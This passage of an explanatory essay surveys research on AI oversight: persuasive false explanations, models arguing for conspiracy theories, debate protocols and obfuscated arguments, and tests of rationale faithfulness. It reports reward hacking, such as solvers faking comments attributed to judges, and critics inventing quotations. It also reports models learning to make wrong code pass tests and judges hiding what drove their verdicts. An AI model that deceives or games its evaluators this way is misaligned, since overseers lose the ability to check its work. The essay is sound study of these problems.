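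One reason is that some wrong answers are hard to defend. For example, a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half of its day-10 size on day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue that this happened on day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. Across all questions and experiments, models conceded in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a wrong answer and in almost none where they had to defend a right one. GPT-5, a newer model, never conceded in 702 conversations, although the experimenters had also removed the questions that had caused the most trouble.

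The persuasive advantage of arguing for the right answer also depended on what people already believed. When Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which the assistant's track record could not bias the comparison, models persuaded 81% of people when arguing for the right answer and 71% when arguing for the wrong one. Using a statistical model, they estimated this advantage at about 17 percentage points for people who were 90% confident in their initial answer, but only 1 point for people with no firm view (50% confident). The difference came mostly from people who were confidently right and therefore hard to mislead.

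The same experiments included human persuaders. On the last question, 65% of people accepted a human's argument for the right answer and 33% accepted one for the wrong answer (d′ of 0.83). For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63% (d′ of 0.44). The difference in d′ could be due to chance, but a likely explanation is that human persuaders often lacked the knowledge to make a wrong answer sound right. If people are used to judging arguments from other people, they may have learned to trust fluent explanations more than they should when a model writes them.

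Successful persuasion was correlated with flattery and misleading statements, but not with the use of mathematics or scientific principles. Appeals to authority were correlated with failure. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the outcomes, since an assistant may have appealed to authority only when it was already losing the argument.

### Persuading with facts, and correcting the result

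Supplying many facts, like supplying a false mechanism, can make a claim sound well supported. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran very large experiments on political issues and reported in 2025 that language models tended to be most persuasive when they packed their messages with information. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this kind of persuasion can support false beliefs. Nearly 4,000 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. In the first three experiments, the models made about a dozen relevant, checkable claims per conversation. The next table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

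| Model | Argued for the conspiracy | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When GPT-4o was not told to be accurate, it was about as good at spreading the theories as at refuting them, though about 90% of the theories were false. Newer models were more persuasive in a fourth experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points and Grok 4 by 21. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow its instructions and argued against the theories, which lowered belief by 14 points.

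The instruction to be accurate worked partly because it made GPT-4o less likely to argue for a conspiracy at all. When it did argue for one, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect, because true statements can support a false conclusion if the model selects them carefully or leaves out context. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. Irrelevant technical detail poses the same difficulty for an overseer, because checking each statement separately would not reveal that a true one doesn't support the claim.

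These experiments don't isolate the effect of factual detail, because no group discussed a conspiracy with a model that offered only encouragement or repeated the claim without evidence. Participants had also chosen theories they already found partly believable, so the results may not apply to claims people consider absurd.

Correction was very effective, at least in the short term. After a model had argued for a conspiracy, the experimenters told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. With standard GPT-4o, it ended 3 points below that level.

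Belief in the claim may have fallen below its starting point partly because people had just learned that someone had deceived them, which would make anyone suspicious of the claim whatever the rebuttal said. An overseer would not usually get such a warning, because whoever gave it would already have to know that the answer was wrong. The experiment therefore shows that these beliefs are not hard to correct, but it doesn't show how to find the ones that need correcting.

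### When the reviewer has an AI assistant

Giving reviewers an AI assistant may not solve this problem, because an explanation that persuades the reviewer may also persuade the assistant. Plausible reasoning misled even strong model judges such as GPT-4o.

How much an assistant helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the reviewer. The invented reviewer from the signal detection example accepts 85% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones when the answers come with explanations. Suppose an assistant has the same acceptance rates, and an answer passes only if both accept it.

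| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 85% | 60% | 0.78 |
| With assistant, independent errors | 72% | 36% | 0.95 |
| With assistant, identical errors | 85% | 60% | 0.78 |

If the reviewer and the assistant make independent errors, the share of wrong answers that get through falls by 24 percentage points. If the same explanations mislead both, the assistant catches no wrong answers that the reviewer missed, but its agreement may make the reviewer more confident.

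Hiding the explanation from the assistant could help keep the errors independent. Suppose the assistant then accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, as the invented reviewer did without explanations. If its errors are independent, the pair would accept about 60% of right answers and 24% of wrong ones. The d′ would still be 0.95, so the benefit of hiding the explanation comes from independence rather than greater skill. But the assistant can't point out a flaw in reasoning it hasn't seen.

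People and models may have somewhat different weaknesses, which would also make their errors more independent. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) links models' confidence to confidence-related expressions in their reasoning and finds no consistent effect of the reasoning's length, whereas people became more confident when explanations were longer. Padding might therefore mislead a reviewer but not the assistant, and a few confident phrases might mislead the assistant. This evidence is only suggestive, because the paper's finding concerns models' confidence in their own reasoning, not their verdicts on other models' answers.

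An assistant that has accepted a false mechanism could be worse for a reviewer than no assistant. It would probably repeat the mechanism in its own words, which the reviewer could easily mistake for independent support. It could also answer the reviewer's objections. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversations persuaded people of wrong answers more than twice as often as bare statements did.

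None of the experiments described here gave reviewers an assistant that had read the same explanation. A direct test could give some reviewers no assistant, some an assistant that sees only the question and the answer, and others an assistant that also sees the explanation. It would need to record the assistant's verdict and the reviewer's initial and final verdicts to distinguish reviewers who followed a misled assistant from those whom the explanation had already convinced.

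## Debate between models as a check on false mechanisms

A second model is more useful to a reviewer if it has an incentive to attack the explanation. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed creating that incentive by training two models in a game where each is rewarded for convincing a judge and one can win only if the other loses.

Debate also has a theoretical advantage over reviewing a single answer. In the JUPE experiments, plausible justifications made model judges more willing to accept right and wrong answers alike. A judge who has to choose between two answers can't be more lenient towards both. If an explanation helps a wrong answer exactly as much as a right one, giving both answers an explanation should cancel the effect.

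### The protocol and its assumption

The basic protocol has four steps:

1. Both models receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.

The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim, which may be true for some questions and judges but not others.

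"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two models debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last disputed point, not compare everything about the two places. Alice would lose if she switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, so a debater can't win by producing one new argument after another.

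Another of their examples shows why lying could be hard. Suppose Alice gives a false figure for how many prime numbers there are below a million. Bob asks her for separate figures for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to her total, at least one must be false, and Bob points to it. They keep halving the range, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which a judge can check even if he could never have counted all the primes himself.

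The lie fails because Bob can work out which half is wrong and the judge can check the final claim. Either condition may be missing in a debate about a false mechanism.

### A false mechanism under attack

In a hypothetical debate, Alice defends the claim about twins and tsunamis by saying that telling twins apart trains the eye for small differences. Bob accepts that parents learn to tell their own twins apart but objects that practice with two faces doesn't make anyone better at watching the sea. Alice replies that radiologists and birdwatchers develop a general eye for detail.

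The judge now only has to decide whether practice at one visual task improves performance at a very different one. This helps because the plausible step no longer makes the weak one seem more credible. But a judge who knows nothing about visual learning still has only Alice's and Bob's conflicting claims to go on.

Now suppose Bob can quote a survey that the judge trusts, which found that 20 of 80 parents of twins detected the tsunami early, and so did 20 of 80 other residents. The judge can compare those figures without knowing anything about vision. Irving and colleagues make the same point about a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the judge never sees the coin.

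Without such evidence, a false mechanism is often easier to assert than to rebut. Take the claim that vaccine production harms the climate because "lyophilization and chromatography" give off carbon monoxide. Bob might reply that lyophilization is freeze-drying, that chromatography separates the parts of a mixture, and that neither burns anything. His answer is longer than the claim and just as technical, and the judge may not be able to check it. Bob might do better to ask Alice which step produces the gas, so that she has to explain. The two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues gave to exam reviewers included no such exchange, so a list of imaginary mistakes went unanswered.

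Debate also can't reveal what neither model knows. Before the trial of the drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, a good opponent could have pointed out the gap in the evidence, but neither side could have told the judge that the drugs were killing patients.

### Flaws that neither side can find

A debater's task is harder when he knows that an argument is wrong but can't tell where. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

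Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known not to be prime. A dishonest debater who claims that it has no prime factors can pick a number X and argue that there are none below X and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number, which is far too hard. Splitting the range further doesn't help, whereas in the prime-counting debate Bob could always work out which half was wrong.

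The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Checking a few steps rarely shows whether the argument is correct. If one step of a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano describe how to build such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and uses it to support the answer. After enough repetitions, the argument probably contains several false premises that each look reasonable.

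Honest arguments in the physics debates could also be long. Barnes and Christiano only partly wrote out two of them, and each already had more than 20 steps. Judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side.

Barnes and Christiano report that they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied. They relied on their own judgement of which arguments were hard to tell apart, so their result doesn't show how often models would use the strategy or succeed with it. The problem doesn't arise with a short false mechanism such as the one about twins, whose weak step is easy to find. The danger is greater when a model spells out hundreds of steps, which it can do easily.

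### Betting on where the flaw is

An earlier protocol, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) present in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limits how much computation the honest side needs. But it requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to avoid that cost by giving the debaters different jobs:

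1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
3. Alice picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks it down further.
4. They repeat this until a person can judge the remaining subclaim directly.

Alice gains when Bob's probabilities are wrong and she correctly predicts the direction of the error. Suppose one of five subclaims is false and neither knows which. Bob can give each an 80% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob will then be off by 20 percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, he will be off by about 4 points. Alice therefore gains little from a flaw she can't find herself.

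The guarantee has two parts. If Alice's answer is false, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward low and needs only moderately more computation than hers. If her answer is true, she can win against any estimator, but only if she knows the right answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small errors in the subclaims have only small effects on the conclusion. If each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

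Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In a chain of n steps that must all hold, ρ equals n because doubts about the steps can add up. This is the highest value possible for an argument with n subclaims.

That is a serious limitation for mechanisms, because usually every step has to hold. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the debate. With three levels, this is about 1/5 if ρ is 1.5 but only 1/625 if ρ is 5. With the smaller reward, Bob's probabilities have to be far more precise for the protocol to separate true answers from false ones. When no sufficiently stable argument exists, the protocol errs on the side of rejecting the answer. An argument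 based on many independent studies showing that a drug works would therefore fare better than a long, correct account of how it works.

There are other conditions too. Bob's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims, about 33,000 for five and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to break arguments down a little at a time. The theorem also treats the human's final judgement as the truth. And it shows that good strategies exist, which doesn't guarantee that training will find them. (The first version of the main theorem contained an error in how it defined stability, which a revision in July 2026 corrects.)

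### Debates with and without a text to quote

The early experiments suggest that evidence the judge can trust matters a lot. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise them in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make people more accurate on questions about long texts. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters quote from a text that the judge couldn't read in full. Debate then worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same kind of task, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

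Those tasks suit debate well because a genuine quotation plays the same role as the survey in the tsunami debate. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested tasks where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. On these tasks, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question directly.

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text on 100 subtopics from ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. People who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct on the question it was about. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

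The gain from debate is statistically significant but probably smaller than it looks, because the group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Its final accuracy of 57.6% is less than two standard errors above chance. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it. Across all three groups, with roughly 320 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. Debate therefore seems to help people with questions like these, but they still get about two in five wrong.

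Model judges gave more varied results:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

(Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant.)

The five proprietary models already knew most of the answers, so a debate had more room to mislead them than to help them. The experiment is therefore a poor test of how such models would judge questions beyond their knowledge. Gemma, a small open model, had the most to learn from the debates but did no better than guessing after reading them. A weak judge may be unable to use a good rebuttal.

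In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a different arrangement, in which a critic comments on a proposed answer. They found that the critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That makes sense, since a critic that can't recognise a false mechanism is no use to the judge.

### When training rewards winning

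In most of these experiments the debaters had no training in debate, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested it on difficult mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a single model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, both to write solutions and to criticise them. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right. For comparison, they trained one model without a critic and another with an answer key.

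| What determined the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who read only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also read a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by only 2 points, but it kept accuracy close to its peak as training continued. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge without solving the problems, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Researchers call this reward hacking. The model used authoritative language and added comments falsely attributed to the judge or the critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

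Debate prevented most of this behaviour, but the critic learned to complain about trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. When the experimenters weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. An invented flaw is as easy to assert as an invented mechanism, so honest solvers can face the same problem as honest critics. Letting the solver reply to the critique helped the weakened judge, although the solver also used capital letters and accusations in its replies.

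When critiques had no length limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues solved this with limits of up to 150 words. But they acknowledge that such a limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error, and a specialist needs room to do that. They also expect models to learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues is relevant to the claim that lies are easy to refute. They trained the critic with an answer key, rewarding it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, although the same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it acted as the judge. Knowing that an answer is wrong is therefore not enough to persuade a weaker judge. They suspect the critic improved slowly because the judge was hard to persuade or gave inconsistent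 verdicts.

### Does technical detail help the false side more?

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, come close to testing this. They generated debates about four detective stories in which one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The 369 human judges had not read the stories. In most debates, one model used a rhetorical technique: jargon, an extra supporting reason, a logical fallacy or repeated appeals to the same starting point. The jargon added no evidence, so a witness's mistake about time could become a "localized temporal inconsistency".

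On average, the techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimate for jargon was 7.2 points (−3.9 to 17.8), so the effect of jargon alone remains uncertain. The estimate for an extra reason, the closest of the four techniques to adding explanatory detail, was 11.1 points (−0.8 to 22.3). Judges didn't seem to notice the jargon. About 49% reported some bias in debates that contained it, the same share as in debates without any of the techniques.

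The published totals also make it possible to calculate how much the techniques helped each side, with all four combined.

| Who used the technique | Judges who chose the culprit |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 51% |
| The side accusing the culprit | 60% |
| The side accusing the innocent suspect | 43% |

The techniques therefore helped the true side by about 9 points and the false side by about 8, which is consistent with their cancelling out when both sides use them. But only 72 people judged debates without any techniques, and the standard error of the difference between the two gains is about 13 points, so a large advantage for the false side could easily go undetected.

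The judges did no better than guessing even when neither side used a technique. The order of the speakers mattered more than the rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges, so typical rhetoric may be less effective. These results show that having an opponent doesn't remove the influence of presentation, but they are weaker evidence about debates where the honest side has a strong case that the judge can understand.

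Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made circular explanations more satisfying but had no such effect on complete ones. If the same happens in debates, jargon will mostly help the side with the emptier explanation, which will often be the false one. Checkable detail could have the opposite effect, because each step added to a false mechanism gives a competent opponent something else to attack.

A direct test would use the same debates in four versions, with mechanistic detail on the true side, the false side, both or neither. Liu and colleagues did not test debates in which both sides used a technique, though developers should expect this when they train both debaters to win. If accuracy is the same with detail on both sides as with detail on neither, the effects cancel. Detecting a drop of 5 percentage points with 80% probability would take about 1,600 independent verdicts for each of those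 two versions. The experimenters should also run every version with and without a trusted source that the debaters can quote, since it could let the honest side expose a false mechanism that the judge could not otherwise check.

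## How rationales are evaluated and rewarded

Even after a debate, the judge decides which side is more convincing. A grader who scores a single rationale by how convincing it is has less to go on, because no opponent points out the weak step. A good pseudo-mechanism will pass this kind of grading because it names relevant causes, puts them in a sensible order and leaves no visible gap, so it is plausible whether or not it is true.

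A rationale can be wrong about the world, like the twins mechanism, or unfaithful, and so wrong about the model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an unfaithful rationale whose facts are fine. GPT-4 said a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim and bacon is pork. But it also said pork belly is not hard to find there, so it wasn't applying a general rule about pork.

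Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how plausible an explanation was and how well it predicted the model's other answers. Rewarding models for plausible explanations may therefore do nothing to make the explanations faithful.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, suggests asking whether a weaker system would pass the same test, such as one that receives a finished answer and writes attractive reasons for it. If it would, a good score shows only that the model can write reasons. (Wang is discussing models that explain human decisions, but the question is just as useful for models that explain their own answers.)

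### Predicting the model's other answers

Counterfactual simulatability measures how well a reader can use a model's explanation to predict its answers to related questions. In Chen and colleagues' version, the reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answers to related questions. The score is the share of predictions that match the model's actual answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about 80% on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50%.

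The researchers also checked that the test could detect bad explanations by making a model argue for the answer it had not chosen, on questions it had got right. The score fell from 83% to 38%. The test can therefore detect a rationale that contradicts the model's normal answer, but it is less likely to detect one that the model made up afterwards to justify that answer.

Readers can often predict a model's answers without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure how much the explanation adds, which they call normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

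NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Here A₁ is the share of correct predictions with the explanation and A₀ is the share without it. If readers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30, or 0.3, which means the explanation removed 30% of the errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in one or two features, such as two heart patients of different ages. Five other language models read the tested models' explanations and predicted their answers. The explanations removed 11–37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model. But 5–15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five readers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it was following a principle of "not taking active measures", but it swerved when the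 sexes were reversed.

A model's own explanations helped readers more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is close to the comparison Wang asks for, and good evidence that self-explanations can do more than sound convincing.

The result may not hold for messier tasks. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, such as strange coding mistakes. When two Qwen models explained their own behaviour, the explanations did not help readers predict it. The researchers then trained the models to give better explanations. The new explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues think their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because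 the earlier tasks involved decisions based on a short list of features.

A false mechanism can get a perfect score on this test if the model applies it consistently. Suppose a model recommends flecainide to every heart attack patient with extra heartbeats and explains that suppressing the beats prevents sudden death. Anyone who read that explanation could predict every recommendation. The explanation would be faithful to the model even though its claim about the drug is false.

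### Changing the supposed cause

Researchers can also test a rationale by changing the supposed cause and measuring whether the answer changes. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that runs such experiments automatically. In one experiment, Gemma 3 27B misjudged the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the inputs were named "a" and "b" instead.

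In another example, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first in the list, the model always chose it, and its reasoning mentioned that the show "was a big hit". When the show was moved to last place, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The rationale was sensible, but it left out the main cause of the choice, which was the show's position in the list.

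*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations, partly because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. Repeating a test therefore matters, because a single changed answer could be due to chance, but a fall from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30 could not.

Many tests plant a cue in the prompt, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and check whether the explanation mentions the cue when it made a difference. An explainer that always mentions the cue can do well on half of such a test. Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 why another model had agreed with a user's opinion about a personal dispute. Opus attributed the agreement to the user's opinion every time, which was wrong in the half of cases where the model would have given the same verdict anyway.

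Training on planted cues may not carry over to other situations either. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Peter Hase and Christopher Potts trained models to write reasoning that another model could use to predict their answers. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a method that gained 35 percentage points with planted cues gained only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

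Interventions also show that a factor matters without showing how. Renaming the inputs removed Gemma's error, but the explanation that the names overrode its arithmetic is still an interpretation. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of their explanations to be partly wrong, so they score only predictions about the experiments.

### Checking each step against outside evidence

To find out whether a mechanism is true of the world, a grader has to look outside the model. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which assured them that the cases were real. Sarkar argues that a model's account of its own answer is just more output, with no special access to how the answer arose, and recommends outside checks such as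 references that users can follow. (The advantage of self-explanations in the experiments by Mayne and colleagues counts against the strongest form of this argument, but not against the advice.)

In a step-by-step check, the grader splits the rationale into separate claims, looks for evidence on each and marks it as supported, contradicted or unknown. The result depends on how the grader combines the marks. A mechanism with four supported steps and one unknown step scores 80% if the grader averages the marks, but counts as unsupported if every step has to hold. The case for the heart drugs would have failed this stricter test, because nobody had good evidence for its last step.

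Irrelevant detail gets past a grader even more easily because it is true. So the grader also has to check whether each step makes the next one more likely, which is harder than looking up a fact. A simple test is to delete the step and see whether the argument gets weaker. Deleting the fact about the visual cortex, for example, doesn't make the argument about twins any worse.

### What an explanation is worth to a decision-maker

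A rationale can pass all these tests and still be useless to the person reading it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose to value an explanation by how much it improves people's decisions:

Behavioural value = B − B₀

B is the average utility of people's decisions when they see the explanation, and B₀ is the average when they don't. The utility u(a, s) is the value of taking action a when the truth is s. For example, a biopsy could have a high value if it finds a disease and a low value if it finds nothing.

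Guo and colleagues compare this value with what an ideal reasoner could achieve. Let R₀ be the reasoner's average utility when it knows only how common each possible truth is, and Rₓ its average when it also makes full use of the information about each case. If Rₓ − R₀ is small, there is little for an explanation to improve. They also prove that the ideal reasoner gains nothing from the explanation itself, because the explanation is computed from information the reasoner already has. It can only help people who would otherwise overlook or misuse that information. (A language model's rationale can also contain facts that the reader doesn't have, and the proof doesn't cover that case.)

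They then reanalysed two studies in which an AI helped people classify texts. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and in the other, whether reviews of books or beer were positive.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlights on words that influenced the AI | +10 points |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 points |
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlights on random words | +7 points |
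| Positive or negative reviews | Four types of explanation | −2 to +1 points |

The random highlights contained no information about the AI's reasons, but they raised accuracy by 7 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 10). Most of the benefit of the real highlights may therefore have come from having any highlights at all. People were not very good at spotting fake reviews on their own, so anything that made them follow the AI more often would probably have helped. In the other task, the explanations added almost nothing to what people could already tell from the text.

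A false mechanism could pass the decision test in the same way, by making people defer to an AI that is usually right. With explanations, for instance, the invented reviewer from the signal detection example accepts 85% of right answers instead of 70%, and 60% of wrong ones instead of 40%. The table gives the average score per answer if accepting a right answer earns 1 point, accepting a wrong one loses 1 or 10 points, and rejecting an answer scores 0.

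| Share of answers that are right | Cost of accepting a wrong one | Without explanations | With explanations | Value of explanations | Best score without reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.59 | 0.705 | +0.115 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.125 | −0.025 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.23 | 0.165 | −0.065 | 0 |

In the first row, the explanations seem valuable, but they only pushed the reviewer towards accepting more answers, and accepting every answer unread would have worked even better. The same explanations do harm when wrong answers are common or have serious consequences. Testers therefore need to use realistic stakes and a realistic share of wrong answers and, as Cai and colleagues advise, report results for right and wrong answers separately.

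### When graders' preferences become training

Graders' preferences matter more when developers train models on them. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the main model to get high scores from it. If describing a plausible mechanism raises the scores of both right and wrong answers, the main model can increase its reward by describing one, which is often easier than answering correctly.

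In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models respond to jargon. They took 100 questions from users of a chatbot site and had GPT-4o write two versions of each answer, one with more jargon. In their example, the plain version mentions "healthy blood pressure" and the technical one "hemodynamic homeostasis". On average, four reward models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%.

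The reward models' 47.5% is just under half, so they were roughly indifferent to jargon, which people disliked. They disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which exceeds the roughly 49% expected if the two sets of choices were unrelated. Training with these reward models would therefore do little to remove unwanted jargon.

People's dislike of the jargon fits Cruz and Lombrozo's finding that replacing plain words with jargon makes complete explanations less satisfying but circular ones more satisfying. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test circular explanations, so we don't know whether reward models prefer jargon that hides a gap. The reward models did prefer answers that made many broad claims to more specific ones in about 61% of pairs, and such vague answers give a grader few steps to check.

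The training data may be partly responsible. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it. This slight preference could mean that experts' answers tend to be both better and more technical. A reward model that learns from such comparisons can't easily separate quality from technical language.

To reduce this preference for jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models on 750 further comparisons in which GPT-4o had added jargon to the answer that people had rejected. The share of pairs in which the models preferred jargon fell by 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 39), to near the human level, while their general performance barely fell. But this training only teaches a reward model to distrust jargon, so it wouldn't help against a false mechanism described in plain words.

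*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that ordinary training on human feedback can make wrong answers look right without anyone intending it. On programming tasks, models learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators had designed. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

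In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to reward solutions that are easy to check. They trained small models to recognise correct solutions, a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the small models would accept, and a "sneaky" model to write incorrect solutions that they would accept. As training went on, people with limited time got better at checking the helpful model's solutions and worse at checking the sneaky model's. So a model that aims to deceive can also learn from this kind of training. Kenton and colleagues (2026) later tested debate training as a way to keep a solver honest during training.

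### The reasons judges give for their verdicts

Model judges often write rationales for their own verdicts, and these can be just as misleading. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two texts and give a reason. The experimenters added labels about when or by whom each text was written. On 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the second 1950, but only 42% of the time when the dates were swapped.

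Neither model ever mentioned a label in its reasons, which cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. The dates must have changed GPT-4o's choice in at least 30 of the 100 pairs, so a faithful judge should have mentioned them quite often. Gemini's omission of the labels is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness in some tests. When it compared short stories, for example, the dates shifted its choices by only 4 points, which could be chance. An auditor who only read GPT-4o's reasons would have concluded that the dates played no part, though swapping the labels reveals their effect.

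Judges may do better if they reason before they answer. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six older models on questions with and without a suggested wrong answer. The next table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer when the prompt attributed a wrong one to an authority, such as a Stanford professor.

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
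|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 23% |
| o3-mini | 22% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16% | 25% |

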